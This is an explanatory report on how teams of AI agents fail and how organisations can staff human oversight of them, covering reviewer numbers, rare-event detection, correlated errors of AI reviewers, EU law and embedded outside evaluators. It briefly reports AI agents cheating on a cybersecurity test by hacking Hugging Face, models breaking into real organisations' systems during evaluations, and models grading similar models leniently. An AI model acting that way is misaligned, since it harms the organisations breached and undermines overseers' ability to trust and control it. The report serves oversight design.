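| Coordination between agents | 32.4% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking it wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) |

The category in the first row, which accounts for 44% of failures, covers much more than badly defined roles. It includes repeating a step and failing to stop, which a single agent could also do. Agents disobeying their role account for only 1.5% of failures, but bad role definitions could cause more than that, because an agent can faithfully follow a bad one.

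Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company. Rewriting the role prompts so that agents respected the company's hierarchy raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a check that the program met the overall aim of the task raised it by 15.6 points. Checking failures were the smallest category in the table, so the most frequent failures aren't necessarily the most useful to fix.

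The order in which agents work affects how a team fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team whose members criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave in. In another team, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

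### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: a coordinator with subordinates, peers, independent copies, and a hybrid in which subordinates could also talk to each other. The study tested 260 combinations of task, structure and model, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and total computing budget. The nine models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

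The table shows average success rates. A few are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

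Peers did slightly better than single agents on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). The software and command-line results are less certain because each combination had only 20 tasks.

Thompson's forms of dependence explain the two extremes fairly well. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and the coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third crafted the wall.

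Teams also put much more effort into coordination. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, compared with 27.7 for a team with a coordinator and 44.3 for a hybrid team. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent less capacity for the task. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, so a team with far more tokens might do better, but that would be partly an effect of the extra tokens, and a single agent might also improve with them. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that single agents did better on questions with several reasoning steps when given the same number of thinking tokens.

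Kim and colleagues report that independent copies amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are easy to misread because they estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for single agents.

The researchers say their most robust finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Their result on whether extra agents help less on tasks that a single agent does well did not pass their stricter statistical tests, although a result showing that success is generally higher on those tasks did. The 45% rule matched 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but teams of peer agents did better than a single agent on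 office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. A developer could use the 45% figure as a reason to test a single agent first, but not as a cut-off.

The best team size is also uncertain. In one test of teams of up to nine agents, those using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while coordinated teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

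### Whether a team uses its best member

When models differ in ability, a team could do well by relying on whichever one is best at the problem. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four models with no assigned roles. The models discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told them which member had the most expertise on that problem.

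| Test (100 problems each) | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | Perfect choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

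Teams that were told who their expert was beat the best single model on four of the five tests. Compared with a perfect choice of member for every problem, their largest loss was about 24%. The abstract reports that such teams lose up to 41.1% of their expert's performance, but in the table that figure is for teams that were not told, and it is measured against the perfect choice of member rather than the expert.

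However, the researchers could name the expert only because they knew which models had answered correctly, which a team at work would not know. Teams without this information did no better than their best model on any test, though most of the differences were too small to mean much with 100 problems.

Knowing who the expert was helped much less in a second set of tests, which used two older and weaker models. In one test, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and one agent had the Coast Guard's reasoning about each item. The team's error was 56% higher than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 59% higher when everybody did. The gap between team and expert was wider in larger teams.

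Transcripts suggest why the teams did worse than their expert. The other agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that did this more had larger errors in two of the three exercises. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was, but their own study did not include human teams. Compromise also had a benefit, since a member told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

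The vote also helps explain this, because the expert had better information than the others but no more authority, so three agents that stuck to their own views could outvote it. If a developer knows which model is best at a task, it makes sense to let that model decide, or to give it the whole task.

A developer with only one strong model also has to decide which role to give it. Kim and colleagues found that teams did better on web research with strong subordinates than with a strong coordinator. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak coordinator and strong subordinates succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. With the other two companies' models, these mixed teams did not outperform all-strong teams. Still, the results suggest that the strongest model may not be the best choice for coordinator.

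### Which lessons from human crews apply

Several problems of human crews have close counterparts in teams of AI agents, but others apply only by analogy, because an agent has no body or career and may have no memory of its last job.

| In human crews | In teams of agents | Basis for the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination takes time | Teams need more turns and tokens | Measured |
| Two people do the same work | Agents repeat steps or produce similar output | Measured, but imprecisely |
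| Handovers lose context | Messages and summaries leave out facts | Measured |
| People defer to rank | A role label can change how readily a model corrects an error | Measured in single agents |
| People get tired | A long history contains more irrelevant material | Analogy |
| People get to know each other | Agents read saved notes about their teammates | Analogy |
| Cross-training takes practice | A developer changes the prompt and permissions | Analogy |

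Coordination overhead is the best-supported parallel between human crews and teams of AI agents. As in the fire experiments, the useful measure is what one more member adds. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests comparing designs that differ by a single agent to see whether the extra agent is worth the added overhead.

Agents in teams clearly duplicate work, but it is hard to say how much. Kim and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 for teams. They define redundancy in one place as the similarity of agents' outputs, and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one agent did. These definitions differ because two agents can write similar text about different subtasks. A clearer measure would count how often two agents claim the same piece of work, as the drone researchers did with their operators.

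*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a classification of the ways handovers between agents can fail, including missing information, references whose meaning drifts, and tasks that go to an agent unable to do them. But a team doesn't always lose more context than a single agent. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, single agents left out facts they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, and teams with a coordinator did so in 8%. Like a standard handover format in a hospital, a coordinator that collects the important facts may prevent more omissions than the extra handovers cause.

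An agent can work all night without getting tired, but its performance may still suffer as its history grows. In *Learning What to Retain*, letting agents save and read everything in a shared memory lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on maths problems and 6.3 on programming problems. An agent needs a shorter or better-chosen history rather than the sleep a sailor needs, so changing the watch every few hours would be useful only as a way to clear that history.

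The effect of status is less clear. An agent can't lose a promotion by contradicting a superior, but it learned from text written by people who can. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that presented the same false claim under different role labels. The rate at which a model explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when only the label changed. The experiment used single agents, so it doesn't show how a junior agent in a team would treat a senior one, but it suggests that developers should test whether a reviewer still objects when the mistake comes from an agent called "chief executive".

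Familiarity and cross-training work differently in teams of AI agents because developers can copy agents. Two copies of the same model have the same general knowledge, and either can take over the other's role if it gets the right prompt, permissions and history. Human crew members might need weeks of practice before they could cover each other's roles. But a new copy has no information about the team's earlier work beyond what the team recorded, so an unrecorded decision is lost when the agent that made it stops running.

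A developer who needs a fourth programming agent can start a copy in seconds, so a team may be short of computing power rather than workers. In the comparison of team structures, a coordinated team used enough turns, on average, for a single agent to make nearly four attempts. Context can also run short because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Splitting a large job gives each agent less to read, but someone then has to decide which facts each agent needs.

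Human attention is harder to increase than the number of agents. Suppose a person can properly check 10 pieces of work an hour and four agents each produce five. Adding four more agents would raise the unchecked work from 10 pieces an hour to 30. Other agents could do some of the checking, but copies of the same model may miss the same errors.

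## Staffing the human oversight of AI systems

An organisation whose AI agents produce more work than people can check has to decide which work people should look at and who may intervene. Its oversight team consists of the people it assigns to monitor, approve, investigate or stop AI systems' actions. These are different jobs, though companies often call anyone who does one of them "the human in the loop". Someone who does one well may not have the time or access to do another.

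### Four oversight roles

A live monitor watches agents as they work and raises the alarm. An approver decides whether an agent may take a particular action, such as sending a payment. An investigator works out what happened in a case that a person or a program has flagged. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the system, even when stopping it is expensive.

| Role | Information | Time | Skill | Independence |
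|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitor | What every agent is doing now | Constant attention | Spotting unusual behaviour quickly | Can raise an alarm without asking |
| Approver | The action, its purpose and what it could damage | Minutes, while the agent waits | Knowing the system the action will change | Gains nothing from a quick approval |
| Investigator | Full logs, the agent's instructions, the staff who set it up | Hours or days | Reconstructing events | Didn't approve the action or build the agent |
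| Stop authority | The danger, and what stopping would disrupt | On call, able to decide in minutes | Weighing uncertain harms | Isn't judged on the agents' output |

Suppose AI agents handle refunds at an online shop. The monitor notices that one of them is refunding far more orders than usual. An approver had let it change the refund limit after seeing the request, but not how many orders the change would affect. The investigator has to find out whether the agent misread its instructions or a customer tricked it. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether to stop all the refund agents, which would leave honest customers waiting.

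Investigators may need much more time than they get. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated, and that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, so the shortage of investigators had created more AI work that somebody needed to check.

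### When one person holds several roles

Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so a small organisation can't give each role to a different person at all hours. It has to combine some roles, and certain combinations are worse than others.

If the monitor also investigates, nobody watches the other agents while the monitor reads logs. The crew of Flight 173 had the same problem when they worked on the landing gear and lost track of the fuel. If the approver also investigates, they may have to judge their own decision using the evidence that misled them. An approver who is also responsible for the agents' output delays their own work every time they refuse a request.

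It makes more sense to give the monitor the power to pause the system. The monitor is likely to see trouble first, and a junior monitor who can pause it doesn't have to persuade a superior, something junior airline pilots often found hard. Somebody else can then decide when to restart it. This arrangement works only if pausing is safe. An agent paused halfway through moving records between two databases, for example, could leave both incomplete.

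When one person holds several oversight roles, those roles can all get busy at the same time, as in other crews. A serious incident produces alarms, urgent requests and cases to investigate just when somebody has to decide whether to stop the system. The organisation should therefore settle in advance who will take over which role.

### How many reviewers a fleet of agents needs

The number of reviewers an organisation needs each day is roughly

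reviewers = flagged cases per day × minutes per case / usable minutes per reviewer

Usable minutes are the minutes left in a shift after breaks, handovers and meetings. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, of which perhaps 300 are usable.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. The other numbers in this example are invented. If 1% of those agents each generate one flagged case a day, and each case takes 15 minutes to review, the organisation has 300 cases and 4,500 minutes of review work a day. It needs 15 reviewers if each spends 300 minutes a day on cases. With 1,000 agents, it would need half of one reviewer's time.

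The answer depends heavily on the flag rate and the time per case, as these figures for 30,000 agents show:

| Agents flagged each day | 5 minutes per case | 15 minutes per case | 60 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 reviewers | 1.5 reviewers | 6 reviewers |
| 1% | 5 reviewers | 15 reviewers | 60 reviewers |
| 5% | 25 reviewers | 75 reviewers | 300 reviewers |

A manager who can't hire 15 reviewers could cut the time per case to five minutes and need only five, but those reviewers would miss more problems, and the staffing calculation doesn't measure how many. Flagging fewer cases has a similar drawback, because some of the cases that reviewers no longer see will involve real problems.

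The organisation also has to specify whether its flag rate is a percentage of agents or of tasks. If each task takes an agent an hour, 30,000 agents running at once complete 720,000 tasks a day. Flagging 1% of those tasks would produce 7,200 cases a day and require 360 reviewers.

Fifteen reviewers would also have no spare time, so any backlog would never clear. To keep reviewers busy only 80% of the time, the organisation would need 19 on duty. Covering seven days a week with people who work five, and allowing for leave, sickness and training, brings the total to about 31 employees. Even they could struggle with a burst of cases. If a faulty instruction made 1,000 agents misbehave at once, reading every case separately would take one reviewer 50 days. Grouping the cases by cause would help much more than reading faster.

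Human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies track whether their ability to oversee research keeps pace as AI does more of it. A company could start by publishing the figures in its staffing calculation, including how many flagged cases nobody reviewed.

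### How people approve and interrupt agents

Some of the best data on approvals come from people supervising their own agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how users' approval habits change as they gain experience.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study.

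These users seem to be moving from the approver's role to the monitor's, letting the agent start work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a better use of their attention than approving every command, as long as they notice mistakes in time and can undo them. Programmers can usually undo mistakes because they keep earlier versions of their code, but someone supervising an agent that sends payments may not be able to.

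The extra interruptions may have other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start than those who gave up. As jc-aiwiki notes, the default settings require approvals, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit them.

An agent also gets harder to watch the longer it works. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user is unlikely to watch closely for that long, so the agent may go wrong well before anyone interrupts it.

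Resilient Cyber also reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention, because if 95% of the requests are harmless, a perfect approver would approve 95%. To find out, an organisation has to know which requests users should have refused. It could insert some harmful requests that can't actually run and count how many of them get approved.

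The study also can't show how well a dedicated oversight team would do. Claude Code users know what they asked for, which should help them notice when the agent misunderstands. But they also want the work finished, which gives them a reason to approve quickly. A separate approver would have less context but might be more patient.

### Looking for something that almost never happens

Mackworth's observers got worse the longer they watched. People also miss more when targets are rare, even in a short session. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

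Serious misbehaviour by AI agents can be much rarer than that. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Kelly recounts in *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs* that the company found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one for every 47,000 runs.

Software can narrow the search, but reviewers will still see mostly false alarms. Suppose a filter catches all three incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. Reviewers would then have 1,413 cases to read, which would take one person about 71 days at 15 minutes per case. Because only three of the cases are real, a reviewer who dismissed every case would be right 99.8% of the time.

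Planting cases with known problems, as a clinic could do with old mammograms, also makes real problems feel less rare. If a team reads 300 flagged cases a day, adding 33 planted ones would bring the share with a problem to about 10%. This would add 11% to the workload, so a team of 15 would need one or two more people. The planted cases should resemble real misbehaviour, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests instead of the misbehaviour.

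Letting people change their minds may also help. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. This suggests that in some of the misses, people pressed a key too quickly and noticed the target a moment later. An approval system could delay each action for a few seconds so that the approver can take the decision back.

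### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems, together they will miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if their mistakes are independent. Two people with the same training, looking at the same screen, will probably find the same cases difficult, so they will probably miss more than 1%.

If each reviewer misses a share m of problems, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

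share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The m² term is the share both would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest comes from difficulties they share. With m = 10% and r = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Correlation (r) | Missed by both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
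| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Having a second person check each reviewer's work would double the team from 15 reviewers to 30. At r = 0.5, the organisation would get the same result by helping each of the original 15 cut their misses from 10% to 5.5%, perhaps with better information or more time per case. If it pays for a second reviewer, it should try to lower r. The second person could decide before seeing the first one's verdict, start from different evidence, or have a different background.

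Requiring both people to approve an action also increases wrong refusals. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests, with the same correlation of 0.5, at least one of them will refuse 14.5% of those requests. That rate may be acceptable for large payments but a nuisance for routine file changes, which people might then find ways to exempt from review.

Medical studies of adding a second checker give mixed results. In the mammography research described earlier, a second radiologist added only a small share of the cancers found. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018) found a larger benefit among 43 pairs of nurses treating a simulated patient.

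| Planted error | Detected with a single check | Detected with a double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong medicine vial | 54% | 100% |

The double checks did better than the formula predicts even for independent reviewers, who would have caught about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong vials. With so few pairs, this could be chance, or checking together may have made both nurses look more carefully. The formula assumes that a second person doesn't change how the first one works, but people can also do worse in pairs if each relies on the other. Neither study tested people reviewing AI agents, so an oversight team should measure what its own second reviewers catch.

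### Language models as second reviewers

A language model can review thousands of cases without extra staff, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

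| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They aren't values of r, which also depends on how often both are wrong. They still matter for a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares, because it will approve a wrong answer that matches its own, whereas two different wrong answers would warn of a problem.

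More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing a reviewer model from another company may help only a little. After allowing for other factors, pairs from the same company agreed in their errors more often than pairs from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They started from an existing one:

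similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. When two reviewers have the same error rate, this similarity equals the r in the formula for two reviewers. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gave each answer.

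They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The mistakes were more alike among the more capable models.

Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Nine models marked written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and the pattern held even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had been right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

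Both studies used exam-style questions and models that newer ones have overtaken. Reviewing an agent's work may be easier than answering an exam question, because a reviewer can often test whether a program runs without knowing how to write it. But the trend in both studies gives little reason to expect more capable models to share fewer blind spots. A company choosing an AI reviewer should test candidates on cases its agents got wrong, instead of assuming that another brand's model won't make the same mistakes.

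People still have to check what the AI reviewer lets through. A team that reads 100 randomly chosen unflagged cases a day, at 15 minutes each, needs five more reviewers. The sample would seldom include an event as rare as Anthropic's three incidents, but it could reveal a frequent mistake that the agents and the AI reviewer share.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

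These duties cover much of what the four oversight roles need. But Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum time per case. It also does not generally require different people to hold different roles. An organisation could therefore assign a trained person far more cases than they can read, even if that person has a stop button. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

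The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could cover many of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

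The word "separately" matters because the benefit of the second person depends on r. However, the Act's introductory recitals say that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that it could be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. Two colleagues who click "confirm" one after the other might therefore satisfy the rule while making nearly the same mistakes.

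These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An oversight team made up of a company's own employees isn't fully independent, however well it divides the work. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators mostly have the investigator's role. They can examine evidence and publish findings, but the company still decides whether to stop a training run or delay a release. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture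 on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

By late November, the two companies had made different amounts of progress. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

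OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is narrower, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Time or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months |
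| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

This is much less access than an employee has. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company approves in advance which staff they may talk to, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

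An investigator also needs employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues may now hesitate to tell an assessor what to look for.

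Independence can also conflict with the need for more people. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, far more than a small nonprofit could spend. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against embedding anyone with other significant business with the company.

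Answering a single question can take a lot of work. In an earlier study, separate from the embedded programme, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and about fifteen staff interviews, to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up too, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

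METR's access still let it form a second opinion that outsiders could not have formed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Six people can't review everything at a company of that size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. With the invented figures from the staffing sum, six people could read 120 flagged cases a day, or 40% of those from 30,000 agents, but would then have no time for interviews or tests of their own. They would do better to check samples of the company's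 reviews and investigate a few serious cases in depth. For those cases, they need someone at the company with the authority to stop the system, and an agreed deadline for that person to respond.
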